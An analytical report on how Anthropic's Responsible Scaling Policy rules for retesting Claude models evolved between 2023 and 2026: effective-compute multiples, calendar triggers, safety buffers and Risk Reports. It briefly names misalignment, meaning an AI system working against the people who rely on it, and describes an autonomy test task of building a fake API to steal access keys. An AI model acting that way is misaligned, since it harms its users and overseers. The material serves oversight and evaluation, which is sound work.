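# When Anthropic Must Reassess a Claude Model: Effective-Compute Multiples and the "Notably More Capable" Standard

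## Why Claude models are retested, and what effective compute measures

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary document on how it will manage catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy depends on testing, because Anthropic has to know roughly what a model can do before deciding how strong the model's safeguards should be. Claude keeps changing, and a test result applies only to the model as it was when tested, so Anthropic needs a rule for when to test again. From 2023 until it rewrote the policy in February 2026, that rule relied on effective compute, which expresses how much better one model is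 than another as a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

### Capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which Anthropic judges that a model needs stronger protection. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of protections, and higher numbers mean stricter ones. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. In the 2023 version, ASL-1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for Claude 2 and its contemporaries, which might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic promised to secure ASL-3 models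 well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also promised to have experts try to extract dangerous help from these models before any release, and to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated the two meanings by using ASLs only for safeguards and describing abilities with thresholds. One threshold covered AI that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covered AI that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model fell far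 enough short of each threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research. The policy still uses ASLs as names for safeguards already in place. For future models, Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead of prescribing fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid.

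Anthropic can declare a threshold met before any released model has reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold for automated AI research met in its amended share prospectus of November 10, 2026, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document of test results that accompanies the model), dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain.

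### Why one round of testing is not enough

Full tests are slow. Anthropic said in 2023 that testing a model partway through training takes effort, and that a serious test will probably require fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic hoped to finish a full assessment within about a month.

Part of testing a model is elicitation, which means drawing out everything it can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a bioweapons test even if it has all the relevant knowledge, so testers need versions without that training. They also need good prompting. Two basic techniques are chain-of-thought, where the tester asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, where the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. In an October 2024 review, which remains on its policy web page, Anthropic admitted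 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques like these (Anthropic, 2026). A weak test makes a model look safer than it is, which is a reason not to rush testing.

Meanwhile, the models improve at two stages. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). Anthropic's 2023 text also included prompting, tools and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work) among post-training techniques, so the term overlaps with elicitation.

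Post-training can change a model a good deal for very little money. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic's 2024 policy links to, surveyed post-training techniques and estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same benefit. Most techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Teaching one model to use a web browser took about 0.01% of its training compute and improved its results on a question-answering benchmark as much as a more than 13-fold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own, and a technique that is worth a factor of 13 on one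 benchmark may do nothing on another. Still, a model that was safely below a threshold in January could be closer to it by June without any new pretraining.

So a model can cross a threshold between two tests. In 2023 Anthropic tried to guard against this by designing its tests to give early warning, with a safety buffer of about six times in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. The buffer helps only if the next test comes soon enough. If a model scores just under the warning level, a fourfold rise in effective compute brings it to just under four times that level. The dangerous level is six times the warning level, so training can continue by a further factor of 1.5 while the testers work. With a tenfold gap between tests, the model could pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it again. This reasoning is sound if the buffer is sixfold, but Anthropic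 conceded in the same 2024 review that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size.

### Effective compute, step by step

The raw ingredient is arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models there is a standard approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also use:

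C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Tripling either the parameters or the tokens triples the compute.

Raw compute doesn't account for improvements in technique. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training procedures and data, so a given number of FLOPs yields a stronger model than it used to. Ho and colleagues count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. They estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their estimate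 covers pretraining but not post-training.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 times the FLOPs of the old one, using a method that is twice as efficient. Effective compute has risen 3 × 2 = 6 times, so the new model should perform like one trained the old way with 6 times the compute. Anthropic does the same calculation in a footnote to the 2026 policy, where a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". If that is a normal year's growth, a year at double the pace would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

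FLOPs are easy to count, but the efficiency factor is harder to measure, so developers usually infer it from performance. A common measure of performance is loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (2 and 10 in these two cases), so Pachocki (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

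Loss is useful here because it falls along a fairly smooth curve as models grow. Ho and colleagues start from this form of the curve:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, and the other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to results. Better methods are represented as higher "effective" values of N and D, which grow from year to year even if the actual values don't change.

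A developer can use such a curve to estimate a new model's effective compute by finding how many FLOPs the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. In an invented example, the old method reaches a loss of 2.00 with 10²⁴ FLOPs, 1.92 with three times as many and 1.87 with six times as many. A new model, trained on 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs with a better method, reaches 1.87. The old method would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the new model has six times the effective compute of the old-method model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the better method accounts for a factor of 2. Davidson and colleagues use the same procedure for post-training, with benchmark scores in place of loss.

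The multiplication is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of compute and on the model chosen for comparison. A method that doubles efficiency in a small training run may therefore produce a larger or smaller gain in a large one, and two careful people could report different multiples for the same model.

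Loss also doesn't fall at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines figures OpenAI released for 13 of its models, all scored on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls about as much in three months as it previously did in 21. These figures are for OpenAI's models, not Claude, but they show why a retesting rule that counts only months can allow very different amounts of progress between tests.

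### Anthropic's two definitions

In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed to track this by following how capabilities scale, and gave loss on a test set as an example.

The example does not quite match the definition, which counts better fine-tuning, because pretraining loss cannot measure it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If reinforcement learning made a model much better at writing code, its pretraining loss would not change. In 2023, Anthropic had a separate provision for testing every three months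 to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

The 2024 definition is narrower. Under it, a K-fold increase in effective compute means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as if Anthropic had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This measure is more closely tied to dangerous capabilities than loss on general text is, since improvement only at poetry should change it very little. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to a different metric with a similar aim.

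Read strictly, the word "pretrained" means that K stays at 1 if Anthropic improves a model through post-training alone, however much better the model becomes. Anthropic counted post-training in calendar time instead, explaining that it did not yet have a metric to estimate the effect more precisely.

Elsewhere in the same 2024 document, Anthropic used effective compute more broadly, to include post-training improvements. It needed a normal pace of progress to define its threshold for AI research, so it estimated that the effective training compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The estimate multiplies three yearly growth factors: 4.2 for raw compute, 2.8 for better algorithms (based on a halving time of eight months) and 3 for post-training, a figure Anthropic labelled informal. At 35-fold a year, a fourfold rise takes a little under five months. If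 post-training is excluded, as the 2024 definition requires, growth is about 12-fold a year and the same rise takes nearly seven months.

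## What each version of the policy required

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP, numbered from 1.0 to 3.4. It rewrote the rule for reassessing models twice, in version 2.0 (October 2024) and version 3.0 (February 2026), and then adjusted the new rule three times in under five months. In the table below, a comprehensive assessment is the full round of dangerous-capability tests plus Anthropic's written argument about what the results mean. A Risk Report is a single document covering the risks of all Anthropic's publicly available models and some models that only its staff use.

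| Version | Progress trigger | Calendar trigger | Baseline for measuring progress | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | 4x effective compute, including partway through training | 3 months | Not stated; in effect, the previous evaluation | Test for the abilities of the next safety level |
| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | "Notably more capable": 4x effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | The last model to go through a comprehensive assessment | Carry out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month |
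| 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 (from February 2026) | "Significantly more capable", with no number | 3 to 6 months | The models in the latest Risk Report | Progress trigger: publish a discussion of how the model changes the risk analysis. Calendar trigger: publish a Risk Report |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (from May 2026) | "Significantly more capable", with no number | 3 to 6 months | All models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Progress trigger: publish an analysis of the model's risks. Calendar trigger: publish a Risk Report |

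### Version 1.0: every fourfold jump and every three months

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for the abilities of the next AI Safety Level after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. At the average pace Anthropic estimated a year later, pretraining gains come to a factor of only about 1.9 in three months, so the three-month trigger would normally have come first. The compute trigger mattered for large jumps, such as those from a big new training run.

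The testing requirement also applied during a training run. Training a large model takes months, and the model becomes more capable throughout. If a run was going to end at 20 times the effective compute of the last model tested, Anthropic had to test at 4 times and again at 16 times that model's effective compute. Training could continue during the tests unless one triggered a warning. Testing a partly trained model is difficult because it has not yet been fine-tuned, and its performance may not rise linearly with compute in the middle of a run. Anthropic promised to fine-tune these models specially for the tests, and relied on the safety buffer to cover some of the remaining risk.

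Anthropic aimed for a buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue between them. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would still be just under two thirds of the feared level after a fourfold rise, which leaves the margin of 1.5 worked out earlier. The margin is the buffer divided by the interval. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might call for a test at every doubling, which would give a margin of 6/2 = 3 with the same buffer.

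A margin of 1.5 lasts longer when training is slower. In a run that starts from scratch and uses the same computing power every day, going from four times the warning level to six times takes half as long as reaching four times did. If reaching four times took 80 days, the testers would have 40 days before the run reached six times.

In practice, Anthropic had to build the buffer into the tests' pass marks. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, one of which was to build a working imitation of its own API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic presented the 50% mark as implementing the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting 50% with a factor of six. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not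 explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

A warning had set consequences. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to switch them on before training any further. If they were not, it had to pause training and find out how dangerous the model really was:

- If the tests had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new ones, update the policy and then resume.
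- If the model was close to the feared level, training would stay paused until the next level's safeguards were in place.
- If the model had already passed the feared level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, and that the model could set off the warning, the policy also required the company to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

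Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could test in stages, for instance by starting with a simple multiple-choice test and going further only if the model did well. The "evaluation" required every three months was therefore not always a full one. The text also did not say whether to count the three months from the start of a round of tests or from its end, and Anthropic later called the definition ambiguous.

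### Version 2.0: the multiple moves into a definition

In October 2024, Anthropic divided the work into two steps. The first is a preliminary assessment, which Anthropic would carry out on new and existing models "as needed". Its purpose is to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic then defined that phrase. A model meets the standard if at least one of these is true:

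- It performs notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a rise of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated, measured in calendar time.

This revision kept the fourfold multiple in its definition of "notably more capable", although it is often wrongly described as replacing a number with a judgment. Anthropic also relied on the multiple elsewhere in the document. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive who carries out the policy) could limit further training to less than the "default 4x Effective Compute increase". Anthropic also promised that if it lacked the security one model required, it would not train others of comparable or greater capability, defined as 1x or more in effective compute. Its list of changes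 gave the new schedule as 4x or six months, and the only old value it mentioned was three months. The compute trigger stayed at 4x while the calendar trigger doubled, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed tests.

The executive summary of version 2.0 mentions preliminary assessments but gives neither number, so anyone who read only the summary could easily have misunderstood what the policy required.

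Version 2.0 still left room for judgment. Anthropic decided how to measure effective compute, as it had in 2023. The officer could also order a comprehensive assessment that neither trigger called for, but nothing in the text let the officer waive one that was due. The officer did have some influence over whether an assessment was due, because Anthropic would follow the officer's or the chief executive's reading wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous.

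Because the definition's second condition counts only time, a model can qualify as "notably more capable" without any measured gain in capability.

The baseline matters as much as the multiple, because small increases add up when each model is compared with the last one that was fully assessed. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses a model and then trains three successors, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. The successors have 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times the assessed model's effective compute, so the third must have a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic compared each model only with its predecessor, none of the three would set off the compute trigger.

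Anthropic wrote that for models below the standard, "no further testing is necessary." The 2023 text had only implied this, because Anthropic always had to measure effective compute to know when it had quadrupled. But the multiple-choice screen that Anthropic described in 2023 would have tested directly for a dangerous ability, while the 2024 preliminary assessment tests whether a model has progressed far enough to need further testing, using datasets that Anthropic considers relevant to danger.

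A comprehensive assessment had four parts:

- Anthropic had to map the most likely and serious ways in which people could misuse the model or it could cause harm, and argue that it had left no substantial one untested.
- It had to run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflected the model and not a flaw in the test.
- It had to use versions of the model without safety training, and give its researchers enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers.
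- It had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next comprehensive assessment.

The assessment was meant to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible post-training. Anthropic would then write up the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the case was good enough. "Ideally", Anthropic would finish the tests and the two officials would make their decision within about a month of the model's reaching the standard. If only the calendar trigger applied, the decision would come about seven months into the cycle.

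Version 2.0 dropped two parts of the 2023 design. One was the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic replaced with the informal forecasts and a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. Without the buffer, the fourfold interval lost its original justification, which was that it was smaller than the buffer.

Anthropic also dropped the clause on testing partway through training. It still planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and "new" models could include unfinished ones, but it no longer explicitly promised to test a model that crossed 4x in the middle of a run. It did not list this among the notable changes. The threshold stayed at 4x, and dropping the clause may have made little difference in practice, but it loosened the wording of the compute trigger.

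The rule then stayed the same for 16 months. In version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two, but did not change the definition of "notably more capable", the officer's discretion or the one-month aim. In version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand and again left the trigger unchanged.

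### Version 3.0: "significantly more capable"

Anthropic had begun using triggers without numbers shortly before it rewrote the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the first such report, for Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026. This promise was in addition to the fourfold rule.

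Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks later, presenting it partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version no longer required the preliminary assessment, the comprehensive assessment or the fourfold multiple. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available at the time of publication. That range includes both earlier calendar triggers, but the interval is now measured from one report's publication to the next.

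Between reports, Anthropic must also publish a discussion when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model in the latest Risk Report. The discussion, which can appear in the system card or elsewhere, must explain how the new model affects the report's analysis and cover the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

Version 3.0 does not define "significantly more capable", either by a multiple or by a list of conditions like the one in version 2.0. The switch from a number to a judgment therefore came with version 3.0, 16 months later than commonly described. Anthropic makes the judgment itself, and the Responsible Scaling Officer rules on questions of interpretation. Given the data, someone outside the company could in principle have checked a claim that a model was below 4x, but there is no agreed figure for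 checking whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

Unlike earlier versions of the policy, this one has a separate rule for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Such a model comes within the scope of a Risk Report if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope. Within 30 days of determining that an internal model is in scope, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how it changes the analysis. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, however long the model has been in use.

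### Changes between April and July 2026

In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic kept the trigger for public models but changed the baseline for internal ones. It would now compare an internal model with the models in earlier Risk Reports instead of its public models. This can put either fewer or more internal models in scope. If a Risk Report has already covered an internal model that is riskier than any public one, a slightly riskier successor would be in scope under version 3.0, because it clearly exceeds the public models, but might not be under version 3.1. If Anthropic has released a powerful public model since its last report, though, the new baseline is lower than the old one and brings more internal models into scope. Anthropic called the version 3.1 changes mostly clarifications and did not mention this one in its summary of them.

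Version 3.2, effective April 29, gave new powers over external review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic listed no change to the triggers.

The larger rewording came in version 3.3, effective May 26. Anthropic said it was refining its approach to "off-cycle updates", its new name for the analyses it publishes between Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Those risks are the production of chemical or biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings (an AI system working against the people who rely on it) and automated research. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or any other public document. On a literal reading, a model counts as already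 analysed if Anthropic has published an analysis of any one of these risks.

This moves the baseline forward more often. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases model B, which is significantly more capable, and analyses its risks in a system card. A month later it releases model C, which is slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must analyse C's risks, because C is significantly more capable than A and B was not in the report. Under the newer wording, it compares C with B and does not have to analyse C until the next Risk Report. This is sensible because a reader who has the analysis of B gains little from another one a month later. The weakness is that a short passage in a system card can reset the baseline, whereas version 2.0 required a comprehensive assessment.

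The rule for internal models has also narrowed. In version 3.0 it covered risks from all of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons, but by version 3.4 it covered only high-stakes misalignment and automated research. An internal model that was much better than its predecessors only at weapons design would no longer require a publication before its release.

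Version 3.4, effective July 8, added a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before a Risk Report comes out. The report has to cover the models in use on that date, but Anthropic may leave out newer ones. A model released the day after the coverage date could therefore go about seven months without being covered, because the report that omits it could come out a month later and the next one up to six months after that.

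### A duty to test and a duty to publish

The 2026 change removed a number from the triggers and also changed what they required Anthropic to do. In the first two versions, the triggers required Anthropic to test a model, and the result determined what it could do next. Under version 1.0, a warning could halt training. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards to any model it could not show was safely below a threshold. From version 3.0 on, the triggers instead require Anthropic to publish something, which could be an analysis based on thorough new tests or a few paragraphs arguing that the new model changes little.

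The policy still requires testing, but now as part of a Risk Report. For each model in scope, Anthropic must report capability evaluations and alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), with their results. This is broader than the 2024 rule in one respect, because every model on public sale at the coverage date must appear in a Risk Report, whereas a model below the standard previously needed no further testing. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, so a modest upgrade could share much of its predecessor's analysis.

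The timing also changed. The 2023 triggers could apply during a training run, but the 2026 triggers depend on public or internal deployment, so a model still in training does not set them off, however capable it is.

Publication gives outsiders more to examine than an unpublished test would, but the evidence still comes mostly from the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

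A hypothetical release shows how the versions differ. Suppose Anthropic completes every required assessment and report on January 1, then releases an improved model with three times the effective compute on April 1. Under version 1.0, it must test the model because three months have passed. Under version 2.0, Anthropic finds in its preliminary assessment a threefold gain and three months of elicitation work, both below the standard. It need not test further unless the officer asks, but a comprehensive assessment is due on July 1, with a decision by about August 1. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must decide whether a threefold gain makes the model "significantly more capable". If so, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks at release. If not, the first document the policy requires it to publish is the next Risk Report, due by July 1.

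## Anthropic's case for changing the rule

Anthropic explained its 2024 change to the retesting rule in some detail, but in 2026 it gave no specific reason for dropping the fourfold figure. Some of the reasons it has given favour testing less often, some favour a better measure than effective compute, and a few favour having no fixed number. Someone could accept the case for a six-month clock and still want to keep the fourfold trigger, as Anthropic did from October 2024 to February 2026.

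### The case for a longer clock

In its list of changes for version 2.0, Anthropic said that a three-month cycle had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible given the kinds of test involved. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published five months earlier, describes question-and-answer tests as quick to run but possibly a poor guide to real danger because of their constrained format. Human trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, are more informative about misuse, but they need expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. Tests of what a model does on its own need realistic virtual environments, isolated machines and, if the model uses the internet, staff to review its actions.

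A team that has to finish a round of tests every three months has good reason to choose quick tests and little time to improve slow ones. If a full round takes about a month, as Anthropic hoped in 2024, quarterly testing takes four months of the year and half-yearly testing takes two. The two months freed up could well be more useful for improving the tests than for running two more rounds, since repeating a weak test does little to fix its flaws.

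Anthropic published no figures on staff time, and it did not name any tests it had skipped for lack of time. The best public evidence is its own review of how well it had followed the policy in the first year. Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- Its most recent round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks in the policy with others without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
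- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- It had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

The missed deadline is weak evidence for a six-month interval. Anthropic used the three extra days to improve its elicitation and believed this made the tests better, which suggests that the deadline was limiting their quality. But the new rule added about 90 days. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay, and a clearer rule about when the three months began and ended, which Anthropic also said it needed, might have done so too.

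The missing elicitation techniques matter more. Teams in a hurry might well leave out these standard methods, but they might also leave them out because nobody had a checklist. Anthropic's direct remedy was to start tracking such gaps systematically, which it could also have done on a three-month schedule. The review does not show how much of the problem was due to a shortage of time.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that better elicitation might have produced "slightly better model performance" and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. Its summary there left out the buffer, the shortfall most relevant to how far apart tests could safely be. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commentator on AI companies' safety policies, doubted that the elicitation gap was small. In *Anthropic announcing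 our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), he quoted Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, an earlier model, in which the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. He still thought it unlikely that better elicitation would have shown a model crossing a threshold, and called six months fine "for now".

Weak elicitation only partly supports a longer interval between tests. Testers need more time, but the last test may also have understated the model's abilities, which leaves less room for improvement before the next one.

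A longer interval between tests also allows more progress between them. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for leading models, with post-training included, grew 35-fold a year, which is about 2.4 times in three months and 5.9 times in six. The 2023 buffer was sixfold, so if Claude improved at that average pace, a model that had just missed the warning level at one test would be almost at the feared level when the next round began six months later. After another month of testing, the rise would be about eightfold.

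By then, Anthropic was relying instead on a judgement that its models were well short of the thresholds. That makes a six-month interval reasonable for a model far from any threshold, but the argument weakens as models get closer. The 2024 rule did not automatically shorten the interval as models approached a threshold, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could step in.

Anthropic continued to cite thoroughness after the 2026 rewrite. When it introduced the coverage date in July 2026, it said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, without staff having to add very recent changes at short notice.

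By then, the company had also found that some of its most informative studies took too long for any of these schedules. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Anthropic therefore supported a large laboratory trial, among other work, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Extending the interval from three months to six doesn't solve that problem. The developer still has to estimate what an old model's result implies for a new one, and for that it needs some measure of how much the models have improved.

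### Post-training and the search for a better measure

Anthropic measured post-training improvements in months because it had no better metric. It said that combining these gains with the rest of effective compute was an ongoing area of research.

Measuring how much a model has improved is difficult partly because, as Anthropic pointed out in May 2024, no clear line separates trying very hard to elicit a dangerous ability from training a model to have it. Suppose one team spends a week improving its prompts and another spends two months fine-tuning the same model for the same task. The second team will probably report a much larger gain, and there is no agreed amount of effort at which to compare them. Calendar time is a crude measure, but anyone can check it, and a company can't put off a test by disputing how much its model has improved.

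Rough estimates of post-training gains did exist, including those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues and Anthropic's own informal figure of threefold a year. At that rate, post-training would multiply effective compute by about 1.7 in six months and take about 15 months to reach fourfold. So for post-training alone, at an average pace, the six-month rule required reassessment much sooner than a fourfold trigger would have.

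The calendar trigger works less well when progress comes in jumps. Suppose that, a month after a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic discovered a post-training technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute, which would not be unusual by the standards of that survey. The calendar trigger would not require another assessment for five months, and the compute trigger would not require one at all, because it did not count post-training. The officer could order an assessment, but only if someone noticed the jump and decided it mattered.

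Counting pretraining and post-training progress separately creates another gap. At the average rates in Anthropic's estimate, pretraining improves by about 3.4 times in six months and post-training by about 1.7 times. Both are below the fourfold threshold, but the combined improvement is about 5.9 times. A combined fourfold trigger would have required a test after a little under five months, even with the rough figure for post-training. The lack of a precise metric therefore justified keeping a time limit as a backstop, but it didn't justify leaving post-training out of the multiple, because Anthropic could have used a cautious estimate until it had a better one.

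Effective compute was also a new metric, which was a separate concern. But in 2024 Anthropic discussed only replacing it with a similar metric, not doing without one.

An unreliable measure can also be a reason to test earlier. Suppose Anthropic's estimate of effective compute could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (an invented figure, since the policy gives no margin of error). A measured fourfold rise could be a true rise of about 2.7 to 6 times. To be sure of testing before the true rise passed fourfold, Anthropic would have to test when the measured rise reached 2.7 times. Abandoning the multiple would make sense if the error were so large that a measured fourfold rise was almost no evidence of the true rise, but Anthropic did not claim this.

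The same goes for the safety buffer. Anthropic couldn't predict the buffer's size, which gave it an honest reason to stop promising a factor of six, though it kept such predictions as a long-term aim. But a company that doesn't know how much room it has should, other things being equal, test more often. Measuring the buffer also differs from measuring progress. Anthropic might know quite accurately that a new model is three times better than the last one without knowing how much more capable the model would have to be to become dangerous.

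### What Anthropic said about compute and capability

Anthropic did not justify dropping the multiple by arguing that compute no longer tracks what models can do, and some of what it said suggested the opposite. That argument would have been much stronger than the ones it gave, but it does not appear in the 2024 policy, the 2026 policies, the posts announcing them or Anthropic's page of policy updates.

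Anthropic came closest to making this case in May 2024, when it wrote that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that were not obvious in smaller models, and that this made future models unusually hard to anticipate. Ideally, it wrote, the scaling laws for dangerous abilities would be smooth, so that it could predict when a model might develop them. It hoped eventually to forecast precisely how much more capable the next generation would be in a given field. These concerns are about predicting particular abilities in advance. A fourfold trigger doesn't require such predictions, because it only sets when the company should check a model's abilities.

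Five months later, Anthropic defended its record by arguing that the missing buffer had posed little risk because, at present, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". It warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This defence depended on compute still tracking capability.

The doubts Anthropic expressed in February 2026 were about its thresholds. On February 10, it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, when it announced version 3.0, it said that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. A company can be unsure whether a model has reached a particular level and still know that the model is a large improvement on another.

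Anthropic also kept using the idea behind effective compute, as in the "effective scaleup" example in its July 2026 policy. Anthropic admitted in that policy that its threshold for automated research had been hard to apply, but the difficulty it described was telling whether AI was causing progress to accelerate.

The stronger claim also has a logical problem. Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from a model's performance on chosen datasets, so the measure can't easily diverge from that performance. It could fail to track dangerous abilities that the datasets don't capture, but determining whether it does requires evidence from outside the policy.

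### The case for having no number

Anthropic described version 3.0 in its changelog as a comprehensive rewrite and referred readers to the announcement for the reasons. The announcement discussed ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and safeguards that one company could not achieve alone, but it did not explain why Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger.

Anthropic's main argument was about collective action: if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be no safer. This argument concerns pausing and has little bearing on when to reassess a model, because Anthropic can test Claude whether or not its competitors test their own models, and testing need not stop development.

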